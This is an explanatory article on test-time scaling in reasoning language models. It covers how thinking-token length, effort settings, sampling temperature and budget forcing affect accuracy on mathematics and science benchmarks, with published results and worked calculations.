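# Test-time scaling in reasoning models: thinking tokens, accuracy and sampling temperature

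## What do thinking longer and temperature mean in a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it gives its final answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The approach has since become common. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Troubleshooting thinking*, thinking cannot be switched off on Claude Fable 5.2 and several related models. Test-time scaling is how a fixed model's accuracy changes as it gets more computation per question, where "test time" means when the model is used rather than trained.

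People usually believe that more thinking gives better answers. This belief goes back at least to OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which included a chart of accuracy on a mathematics exam rising steadily with thinking time. Whether it holds depends a lot on what "more thinking" means. Temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's text is, also complicates the question. Thinking length and temperature are both easier to understand with some idea of how a language model produces text.

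### Tokens and traces

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word is usually several. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text, and then the process repeats on the longer text.

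This loop never deletes text, so a mistake in the third line remains part of the input for every later line. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) thought this was a large part of why the models of their day did badly at arithmetic word problems, since a solution rarely recovered after a mistake. A reasoning model can't delete its mistakes either, but it can write that an earlier step was wrong and start again, and its training makes it do this often.

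The text a reasoning model generates between the question and the final answer is its reasoning trace. The tokens in the trace are called thinking tokens, and their number is the usual measure of how long the model thought. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains that reasoning models typically stop thinking by generating a special end-of-thinking token themselves. Like any other token, it has some probability at each step, and the trace ends when the software picks it. The length is therefore not fixed in advance, and if there is some randomness in the sampling, two traces for the same question will generally differ in length as well as in wording. Temperature changes the probability of every token, including the end-of-thinking token.

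A trace can also end by hitting the maximum token limit that the user or provider has set. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives the usual length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens, and recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 when starting out. The limit covers both the thinking and the answer, so a long trace can use all of it before the answer begins, and the user still pays for the tokens. This is called truncation, and benchmarks normally score it as a wrong answer.

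Truncation is common enough to matter. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 186 competition mathematics problems, 80 times each. When the model was set to think hard, 2,399 of the 14,880 responses (about 16%) reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, compared with none when it was set to think little.

"Set to think hard" refers to an effort setting, which a model was trained to follow by thinking less or more. OpenAI's levels run from none to extra high, though not every model offers all of them. Anthropic used to let developers set a token budget for thinking. Its models from Claude 4.7 onward reject these budgets and take an effort level instead, and they may skip thinking on a question that looks easy.

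A reasoning trace can be long for different reasons. The question may be hard, random sampling may have happened to produce a long trace, the user may have raised the effort setting, or a researcher may have used budget forcing. Budget forcing means cutting the trace off or preventing it from ending so that the model keeps reasoning. A result found in one of these four cases may not hold in the others.

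### Where the long traces come from

One of the two kinds of training that produce reasoning models is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts each question many times, a program checks each final answer against the known solution, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 16 attempts per question and at first rewarded only a correct answer in the right format. The responses grew longer as training went on, although the reward did not depend on length.

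In distillation, a student model learns to imitate text that a teacher model has written. Guo and colleagues made several smaller reasoning models this way from 800,000 samples of DeepSeek-R1's output, with no reinforcement learning on the students. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used far less data. They trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

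### Temperature

Suppose the model has given each candidate token i a score z_i. The probability of picking token i at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

or, leaving out the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, p_i is proportional to exp(z_i / T). Take a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
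| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

Temperature changes how strongly the model favors higher-scoring tokens, but not their ranking. A token whose score (logit) is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be sampled at T = 1, about 7.4 times at T = 0.5 and about 148 times at T = 0.2.

The effects of these adjustments add up over the many tokens in a trace. If every step has one unlikely token with a probability of 1%, a trace of 1,000 tokens sampled at T = 1 will contain about ten of them on average. Halving the temperature squares all the probabilities and rescales them, which lowers the 1% to about 0.01%, so only about one trace in ten contains any. This can help or hurt, because some unlikely tokens are mistakes, while others may begin a better approach.

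Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. Software treats temperature zero as greedy decoding because the formula would divide by zero at T = 0, but the top token's probability approaches one as T approaches zero. In principle, greedy decoding gives the same text every time, but Hariri and colleagues point out that it may not in practice. Hardware rounding, or the way requests are grouped together, can flip the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and everything after that point may then differ.

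Taking the most likely token each time also doesn't necessarily produce the most likely complete text, or the best one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed with the early model GPT-2 that methods that search for high-probability text tend to repeat themselves, a failure known as looping. Text sampled from the full set of probabilities drifted into nonsense instead. The paper attributes this to the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get picked too often.

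Their remedy was top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities and samples from the set. In the example above with p = 0.9 and T = 1, the top two tokens add up to 0.91, so it keeps only those two, with rescaled probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 0.2 the top token alone has a probability above 0.9, so top-p sampling becomes greedy. This assumes that the software applies the temperature before it makes the cut. If it makes the cut first, two tokens remain at any temperature. Reproducing a study's sampling therefore requires the temperature, the top-p value and the order in which they were applied.

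### The test-time scaling curve

The test-time scaling curve gives a model's expected accuracy as a function of B, the computation budget for each question. The model, the set of questions and the method of using the budget are held fixed, and accuracy is averaged over the questions and the randomness in sampling. The budget is usually a number of tokens, but it can also be a number of traces, or include the computation used by a second model that checks the answers.

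This definition doesn't require the curve to rise, as Hariri and colleagues say explicitly. A method with a bigger budget could avoid doing worse by ignoring the surplus, but only if there is a way to tell when the current answer is better than the one further work would give, and often there isn't.

In an early study, Cobbe and colleagues had one model write many solutions to each problem and a second model, a verifier, score them and pick the best. Accuracy rose until there were about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to larger sets being more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

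These curves compare accuracy on the same questions at different budgets, which is different from sorting one batch of answers into long and short and checking which group did better. A summary number can also hide a curve's shape. Muennighoff and colleagues measure scaling as the average slope over all pairs of budgets, which can be positive even if accuracy falls along part of the range.

### Three ways to spend tokens

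The simplest way for a model to think longer is to generate one longer trace. Each new step can build on everything before it, and there is only one line of reasoning to track. But the model can only correct an early mistake within that same trace.

Another way is to write several traces independently and combine their answers, usually by a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer even if it has less than half the votes. This needs a temperature above zero, because traces written at temperature zero would be nearly identical. OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, with one trace per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 traces, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

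Voting does much less for a model that is usually wrong. In tests by Guo and colleagues on the same exam, 64 votes raised the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, from 9.3% to 13.4%, and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 79.8% to 86.7%.

Producing a correct answer is also different from choosing it. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 responses per question from 20 model configurations on 120 competition problems. The configuration with the best single-response accuracy, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, was right 75.6% of the time with one response. At least one of its 80 responses was correct on 91.7% of the problems, but a vote among the 80 scored only 78.3%. Choosing the response whose tokens had the highest average log probability scored 65.8%, which was worse than using a single response.

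The remaining way is to search over partial traces by starting several, scoring them while they are unfinished, extending the promising ones and dropping the others. This can save a lot of tokens if the scores are good, but with bad scores the search may discard every partial trace that would have led to the right answer, and later computation cannot recover them. Guo and colleagues tried a version of this called Monte Carlo tree search, which strong Go programs use, but could not get it to scale up in training. Text has far more possible continuations than Go has moves, and it proved hard to train a model to score unfinished reasoning reliably.

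Real systems mix the three, which are not equivalent even when they use the same number of tokens. Sixty-four traces of 1,000 tokens and one trace of 64,000 take about the same compute to generate, but only the single trace lets the model use the first 1,000 tokens when it writes the last 1,000.

### The benchmarks

Four sets of questions account for much of the evidence:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, some 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should get them all.
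- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, picked as a representative sample of the test questions in a larger collection called MATH.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America or MAA, sets 15 questions for three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is close to useless. There are two papers a year, which makes 30 problems.
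- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it keeps only questions that both expert reviewers got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%.

The size of a benchmark affects how much a difference in scores means. AIME has 30 problems, each worth over three points, so a model that moves from 50% to 57% has solved two more problems. At a score near 50%, the standard error from the small number of questions alone is about nine points. One question is worth half a point on GPQA Diamond and a fifth of a point on MATH-500.

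Extra thinking also does little for accuracy when the questions are so easy that the model already gets them right, or so hard that nearly all are out of reach. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the best models did so well on GSM8K and MATH that the benchmarks no longer distinguished between them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 in early 2025, so more thinking could have helped it on only about 14 problems.

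## Do models score higher on hard mathematics and science when set to think longer?

Models usually score higher on hard mathematics and science when set to think longer. The best evidence comes from giving one model the same questions at low, medium and high effort settings and comparing the scores. The questions don't change, so a lower score at one setting can't be due to harder questions.

### The o1 chart

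OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 plots the share of AIME problems the model solved on a single attempt against the compute used in training and, separately, against the compute used at test time. The share rises with compute in both plots. OpenAI wrote that o1's performance "consistently improves" with more time spent thinking.

The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. OpenAI left the numbers off the axis. A reader can see that accuracy rises but can't work out how much more compute that takes. Four steps would mean 16 times the compute if each step doubles it, and 10,000 times if each multiplies it by ten. OpenAI also didn't explain how it made o1 think for longer or shorter.

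The plots cover only mathematics, but other results in the same announcement suggest that extra compute may help less on science questions. A majority vote among 64 traces raised o1's score by nine points on AIME but only from 77.3% to 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, where its biology score fell slightly. Voting isn't the same as thinking longer, but OpenAI's next set of figures shows a similar gap between mathematics and science.

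### The gpt-oss curves

Those figures came eleven months later, in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The card covers two reasoning models with downloadable weights, one with about 117 billion parameters and one with about 21 billion. OpenAI trained both to reason at three effort levels, which a user sets by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation.

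These are the scores without tools, in percent. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions.

| Test | 120b low | 120b medium | 120b high | 20b low | 20b medium | 20b high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.3 | 80.4 | 95.8 | 42.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 10.9 |

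Both models scored higher with each increase in thinking on all four tests. On AIME 2025, the larger model's error rate fell from 49.6% to 20.0% and then to 7.5%, so each increase removed about 60% of the remaining errors. On GPQA Diamond, the first increase removed 18% of the errors and the second removed 26% of the remaining errors.

No single run on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 can score 92.5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts. Averaging removes much of the luck in sampling, but not the luck in which problems were on the exam. A gain of 42 points is far too big for either kind of luck to explain. The gains on GPQA Diamond are smaller, but that test has 198 questions and both models improved with each increase in effort. A few other scores in the card fell at high effort, such as the smaller model's score on simulated airline customer service, which dropped from 42.6% at medium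 effort to 38.0%.

OpenAI also plotted the AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond scores against the average combined length of the reasoning and answer, again on a logarithmic axis but this time a numbered one. It reported "log-linear returns on most tasks", which means accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time the length doubles.

The gain per doubling of length can only be estimated roughly, because the card plots the points without listing their lengths. The labels on the AIME axis run from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, which is three doublings. If the larger model's three levels span about that range, it gains 14 points per doubling. If they span four doublings, the gain is nearer 10 points, and if they span two and a half, it is nearer 17. The labels for GPQA Diamond run from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, or four doublings, and the 13-point gain there comes to about 3 points per doubling.

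Doubling the length of thinking therefore helped the same models several times as much in competition mathematics as in graduate-level science. OpenAI credits the strength in mathematics to the models' effective use of very long traces, and reports that the smaller model averaged over 20,000 thinking tokens per AIME problem. More reasoning can't easily supply a fact that a model never learned, and OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weaker results on GPQA Diamond to its size, because that test depends more on knowledge.

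Thinking longer let gpt-oss-20b make up for its smaller size on AIME 2025, but not on GPQA Diamond. At high effort it scored 91.7% on AIME 2025, above the 80.0% that gpt-oss-120b scored at medium effort. On GPQA Diamond it scored 71.5% at high effort, below the larger model's 73.1% at medium. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* groups many more models by how much compute went into their training. The groups with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Each point on its curves is the mean of a group's ten best scores, so the finding applies to leading models, not typical ones.

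Higher reasoning effort improves mathematics scores less when the model can use tools. With tools such as a Python interpreter, gpt-oss-120b scored 72.9%, 91.6% and 97.9% on AIME 2025 at low, medium and high effort, a gain of 25 points instead of 42 without them. Without tools, the model probably used some of its extra tokens at high effort on calculations that a short program can do with fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond, tools never changed gpt-oss-120b's score by more than a point.

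### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis costs

If returns are log-linear, then

accuracy = a + b × log₂(tokens)

where b is the number of points gained per doubling. Getting one more point means multiplying the tokens by 2^(1/b). At 14 points per doubling, that is about 5% more tokens. At 3 points per doubling it is 26% more, and at 1 point per doubling each further point doubles the bill.

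Those percentages apply to the number of tokens the model already uses, so each additional point takes more tokens than the last. At roughly 3 points per doubling on GPQA Diamond, a model that averages 2,000 tokens needs about 520 more to gain a point, while a model that averages 32,000 needs about 8,300 more. Gaining ten points would take ten times as many tokens, compared with only about 1.6 times as many on AIME, where accuracy rises 14 points per doubling.

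OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens adds 10 cents to the cost of a question, and going from 16,000 to 32,000 adds 80 cents. If accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of tokens, both steps add the same number of points.

On a plot with a logarithmic axis, accuracy can appear to rise steadily with thinking time even though each additional point costs more than the last. The extra thinking can still be worthwhile, because a correct answer to some questions is worth much more than 80 cents.

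The curve also has to flatten as accuracy nears 100%. At 14 points per doubling, gpt-oss-120b would go from 92.5% to a perfect score on AIME 2025 after about another half doubling.

### Effort levels in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the same five. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that developers can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra and recommends low effort in place of the old "none" setting.

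Labs publish limited data on these levels, and their main launch tables usually give one score per test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, notes under its tables that each score is the maximum at any effort. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* uses each model's highest available effort except where marked, such as a coding test at xhigh and a test of freelance-style work at high. Taking the best score from several levels slightly overstates a model's performance, because the top score may be partly due to chance. A table of best scores also doesn't show whether medium effort would have done nearly as well.

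Anthropic has published charts of score by effort setting, for instance in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, but the results it describes there are for coding, office work and computer use. The name of an effort level can be misleading, since Opus 5 at its lowest effort passed more of the business tasks in AutomationBench than any other model did.

Anthropic's *Effort*, a developer guide, recommends starting Fable 5.2 at high effort because most of the gain in capability is already there and gains above it are "uneven and depend on the task". It suggests keeping max for measuring the model's ceiling and for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter. For the older Opus 4.7, the guide warns that max adds a lot of cost for a small gain on most work, and that on some less demanding tasks it can cause overthinking, where further reasoning lowers accuracy. In a correction in its *System Card* (2026)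 for Fable 5, Anthropic changed the effort level at which it reported the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from max to high.

Anthropic's advice deserves some weight because the company charges by the token and has little reason to discourage customers from using more. But the advice covers work in general, and Anthropic doesn't address mathematics and science separately.

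### What independent testers measure

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, runs many of them at every effort level and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, which covers science, hard reasoning, coding and office work. The company revises the index often, and scores are comparable only within a version. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 66 on one version and 49 on a later one.

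The August 2025 version was close to this subject because its eight tests included AIME, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on it at four effort levels. The model scored 44 at minimal effort, 64 at low, 67 at medium and 68 at high, and token use varied 23-fold between the levels. The step from minimal to low effort accounted for 20 of the 24 points gained.

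Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives enough detail to calculate the gain per doubling of tokens. The last column below divides the points gained over the level in the row above by the number of token doublings between the two levels.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens (millions) | Minutes per task | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | |
| medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 11 |
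| high | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 6 |
| xhigh | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 0 |
| max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 3 |

Scores do not rise in a straight line, even on a logarithmic axis. If the rate between low and medium had held, max would have scored about 69. Instead, the last step added two points while using 22 million more tokens and twice the time per task. The scores are whole numbers, so the step that shows no gain could have gained nearly a point, but rounding doesn't explain the overall departure from a straight line.

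Fable 5.1 has a flatter curve. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model at its release and found that going from low to max effort multiplied the output tokens by 11, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million, and raised the score from 58 to 66, or about 2.3 points per doubling of tokens. The final step, from xhigh to max, added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. On the newer version of the index in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model scored 38, 43, 47, 50 and 49 from low to max. The one-point drop at max is too small to show that max effort does harm, but it is decent evidence that max doesn't help much on this mix of tasks.

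The number of tokens one model needs to reach a given score is also a poor guide to how many another needs. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), both models scored 53 at max effort on the version of the index then in use, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same score.

When a model works in many steps, higher effort can lower the total cost. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with turn-based puzzle games, rather than exam mathematics, and the player has to discover the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, the software that runs the model and decides what it sees. In the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort for $38,166 and 62.7% at max effort for $26,098.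 The cost probably fell because a model that works out the rules sooner needs fewer turns, though ARC Prize didn't test this. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort.

The other harness lets the model reuse its earlier reasoning between turns. With it, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, including none. In the first harness, the same model's scores on the same games differed by 45 points between low and max effort.

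### Tests with no room left

When longer thinking doesn't raise a model's score, the test may just have become too easy. In 2026 this happens with tests that were extremely hard until recently.

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fable 5 then reached 88%, and in September OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so longer thinking could raise that score by at most 2.4 points.

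Scores on GPQA Diamond also barely change at the highest settings. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists Astra at 96.3% on xhigh and 96.1% on max, a difference of less than one question. These scores don't show that max is worse or that thinking longer has stopped helping in science. The newsletter Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released* gives a clearer example from mathematics, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at medium, high and extra-high effort.

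A saturated test can still show how little thinking a model needs to reach the top. Astra could score 97% on FrontierMath Tier 4 at low effort, or 60%, and the difference would matter a lot to anyone paying for tokens. A table that lists only the best score at any effort doesn't show which. Independent testing at a single effort level has the same limit, and Epoch AI used only maximum effort in the comparison that The Decoder covered.

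Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a harder test of 68 problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. By default, Epoch AI gives each AI system $300 of compute per problem. A dollar budget avoids the question of what "high" thinking effort means on different models, and running the same system at $30 and $3,000 as well would produce a test-time scaling curve measured in dollars. Humanity's Last Exam also leaves some room for improvement, since Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on it with tools.

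### Longer thinking or different thinking

An effort comparison shows that changing the setting changed the score, but not that longer thinking caused the change, because the setting can affect other things too.

Anthropic calls effort in its own models "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and says it affects more than the length of the trace. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and go straight to the action. At higher levels, it may make more tool calls and explain its plan before acting. Anthropic also calibrated Sonnet 5.5 differently from Sonnet 5, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking in each.

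OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss has less on the subject, but it confirms that a keyword in the system prompt sets the reasoning level and that a higher level makes the average trace longer. In learning to respond to the keyword, the model could also have learned a different style of work for each level. At high effort it might try a second method or check its answer by substitution, and at low effort it might commit to the first approach that looks workable. These habits would appear in the data as a difference in length.

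Published effort curves include only complete traces, so they can't show whether a higher effort setting only makes the trace longer or changes the model's approach. A researcher could test this by stopping a high-effort trace at the point where a low-effort trace normally ends. If the setting only changes length, the two should be about equally good at that point. If it changes the approach, the high-effort trace might be worse, because the model would have used its tokens to set out several methods without finishing any.

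A model at high effort uses more tokens on some problems than on others. It may finish an easy problem in 1,000 tokens and use 60,000 on a hard one, and the plotted length is the mean across all problems. An average of 20,000 tokens therefore partly reflects the model using more tokens where more work was needed, and forcing it to use 20,000 on every problem could easily give a different score.

Someone choosing a setting gets the length and the style together, so separating their effects matters little to them. It does matter for the claim that length itself improves accuracy. Testing that claim requires keeping the setting fixed and changing the length directly, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with s1 through budget forcing.

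## What happens when a model is made to continue after it would have stopped?

Budget forcing changes the length of a reasoning trace through the decoding software, so the model, question and prompt stay the same. In experiments so far, extending a trace slightly past its natural end has usually raised accuracy by a few points, and extending it a lot has lowered accuracy.

### How budget forcing works

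To shorten a trace, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token when the number of thinking tokens reaches a limit. It may also add "Final Answer:". The model then has to answer from the reasoning it has written so far.

To lengthen a trace, the software does the opposite:

1. The model reaches a point where the end-of-thinking token would normally come next.
2. The software blocks that token and adds the word "Wait" to the trace.
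3. The model continues from a text that now ends in "Wait".
4. The software repeats this a set number of times, or until the trace reaches a set length.

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the method with their model s1. In one example, s1 was asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". It counted two and was about to finish. After the software added "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and got three.

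The choice of word makes some difference. Blocking the end of the trace twice without adding any word left s1's AIME score unchanged and lowered its scores on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond by 2.8 and 2.5 points. Adding "Wait" each time raised the AIME score by 3.3 points and the GPQA Diamond score by 2 points. "Hmm" did as well as "Wait" except on AIME, where the two differed by one problem.

### The s1 results

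s1 started as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters and no reasoning training. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, threw out the ones that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and picked 1,000 across many subjects, favouring questions with long traces. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the final set were correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

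These are the scores in percent, at temperature zero:

| Test | Before training | s1, stopping by itself | s1 with budget forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on 1,000 examples. Budget forcing added two problems out of 30 on AIME, two out of 500 on MATH-500 and six out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. The AIME score was 53.3% after two "Waits", 56.7% after four and no higher after six. The MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond scores were each about a point lower with four "Waits" than with two. Muennighoff and colleagues report that preventing the model from ending its reasoning too many times can send it into loops, and that a trace can't grow beyond the model's context window.

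Most of the steep rise in the published curves comes from traces that the software cut short. When "Wait" was added six times, the average AIME trace had 7,320 tokens. When s1 stopped on its own in the paper's other runs, it averaged between about 6,100 and 7,000 tokens, so the forced traces were only 5% to 20% longer. The curves are good evidence that stopping s1 early lowers its accuracy, but much weaker evidence that making it continue past its natural end improves it.

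A gain of two AIME problems could also be luck, since scores can change between runs even at temperature zero. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 26.7% to 36.7% with four "Waits", a gain of three problems. That makes five extra problems out of 60 over the two years.

s1.1, released a week after s1, was trained on the same 1,000 questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1. It scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025. Adding "Wait" once or twice changed neither score, but it raised the GPQA Diamond score by three points and the MATH-500 score by one. Budget forcing did not help the better-trained model on the hardest mathematics, where s1 had gained the most.

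### Telling a model how long to think

A simpler way to control length would be to put a token limit in the prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version of s1 on questions that each included an instruction such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens", matched to the length of the question's trace, and tested it on AIME 2024.

| Limit in the prompt | Thinking tokens written | Score (%) | Score when the software also cut the trace at the limit (%) |
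|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7 | 3.3 |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The model wrote between 7,100 and 8,300 tokens whatever limit the prompt set. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that it can't count tokens. Its score still rose with the limit even though its traces did not get longer, a reminder of how much scores on a 30-problem test can vary by chance.

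Counting in steps of about 100 tokens didn't work much better. With a limit of 16 steps, the model used 123 on average, and sometimes it counted down below zero. When the software enforced the limit, the model wrote longer steps if the limit was lower, using 96 tokens per step with a limit of 16 and 56 with a limit of 256.

Telling s1 how long to think failed in a different way. On AIME, it wrote 8,033 tokens when asked for a short amount of thinking and 9,651 when asked for a long amount. With no such request, it wrote 6,109 tokens and scored higher than with either. Effort settings on later models do control length, but developers trained those models to follow them.

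### Forcing much longer traces

s1's forced traces were only slightly longer than its natural ones. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, went much further. They used three students that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

The experimenters controlled the length of the thinking in two main ways. In the first, the software added "Wait" each time the model tried to finish. The experimenters varied the number of "Waits", and the only other limit was the model's maximum output of 32,000 tokens. In the second, the software kept adding "Wait" until the trace reached an exact length, from 256 to 16,384 tokens, and then ended the thinking. The second method gives every question the same number of thinking tokens, whether it is an easy sum or a hard proof.

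With the "Wait" method, the smallest model gave these results on GSM8K:

| Average thinking tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 385 (no forcing) | 82.2 |
| 1,100 | 87.3 |
| 15,980 | 70.3 |

The five-point gain is about 67 of 1,320 problems, too many to be chance, but the loss that followed was more than three times as large. On MATH-500, the same model scored 83.2% when it stopped on its own at 2,657 tokens, gained 1.5 points at 4,983, and fell to 78.3% at 16,109. The other two models' accuracy also rose and then fell. Under the exact method, accuracy declined as the required length grew.

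One GSM8K question concerns a man who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The model correctly calculated his profit as $70,000 when it stopped on its own, and again when made to continue to about 5,000 thinking tokens. At 12,000 tokens it answered minus $10,000, because it treated the $120,000 increase as the new value of the house. The question takes only four lines of arithmetic. The model used most of the 12,000 tokens to check an answer that was already right, and each check gave it another chance to make a mistake.

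Ghosal and colleagues did better by spending the same tokens on several parallel traces and taking a majority vote.

The effect of forcing a model to continue also seems to depend on the type of problem. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) added words such as "wait" to the reasoning of models that could run code. This helped with mathematics, ordering and optimisation, but gave mixed results on spatial, logical and search problems. They also cite a 2025 study by Wu, in which adding "Wait" repeatedly gave inconsistent gains because models often switched back and forth between answers or wrote nearly the same reasoning again.

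### Is the early gain an illusion?

Ghosal and colleagues argue that extra thinking produces even the early gain only by making the model's answers more varied, not by making the model better at the problem. A model that is usually wrong will get the right answer more often if it varies its guesses.

They illustrate this with two bell curves. Treat answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The reward for an answer follows another bell curve with its centre at r and standard deviation w, so answers near r score well. Write d for the distance between r and m, and V for the sum of the two variances, s² + w². The expected reward is then

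E = 1/√(2πV) × exp(−d² / (2V))

As the answers spread out, V grows. The exponential part rises, because more of the answers reach the area around r. The factor in front falls, because a wider curve puts fewer answers in any one place. Taking the logarithm shows where the two effects balance:

ln E = −½ ln(2πV) − d² / (2V)

The derivative with respect to V is −1/(2V) + d²/(2V²), which is positive when V is below d² and negative when V is above it. Expected reward therefore peaks when the two variances add up to the squared distance between the means.

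With w = 1, for example, a model whose typical answer is 3 units away does best when s² = 8, so s is about 2.83. A model whose typical answer is already right does worse with any extra spread:

| Spread of answers (s) | Expected reward, d = 3 | Expected reward, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 2.83 | 0.081 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

The formula gives a curve with the same shape as the GSM8K results, but it holds the typical answer, m, fixed, so any gain must come from spread. Reasoning is supposed to move the typical answer towards the right one. If the distance between them, d, shrinks as the trace grows, the same formula gives a real improvement.

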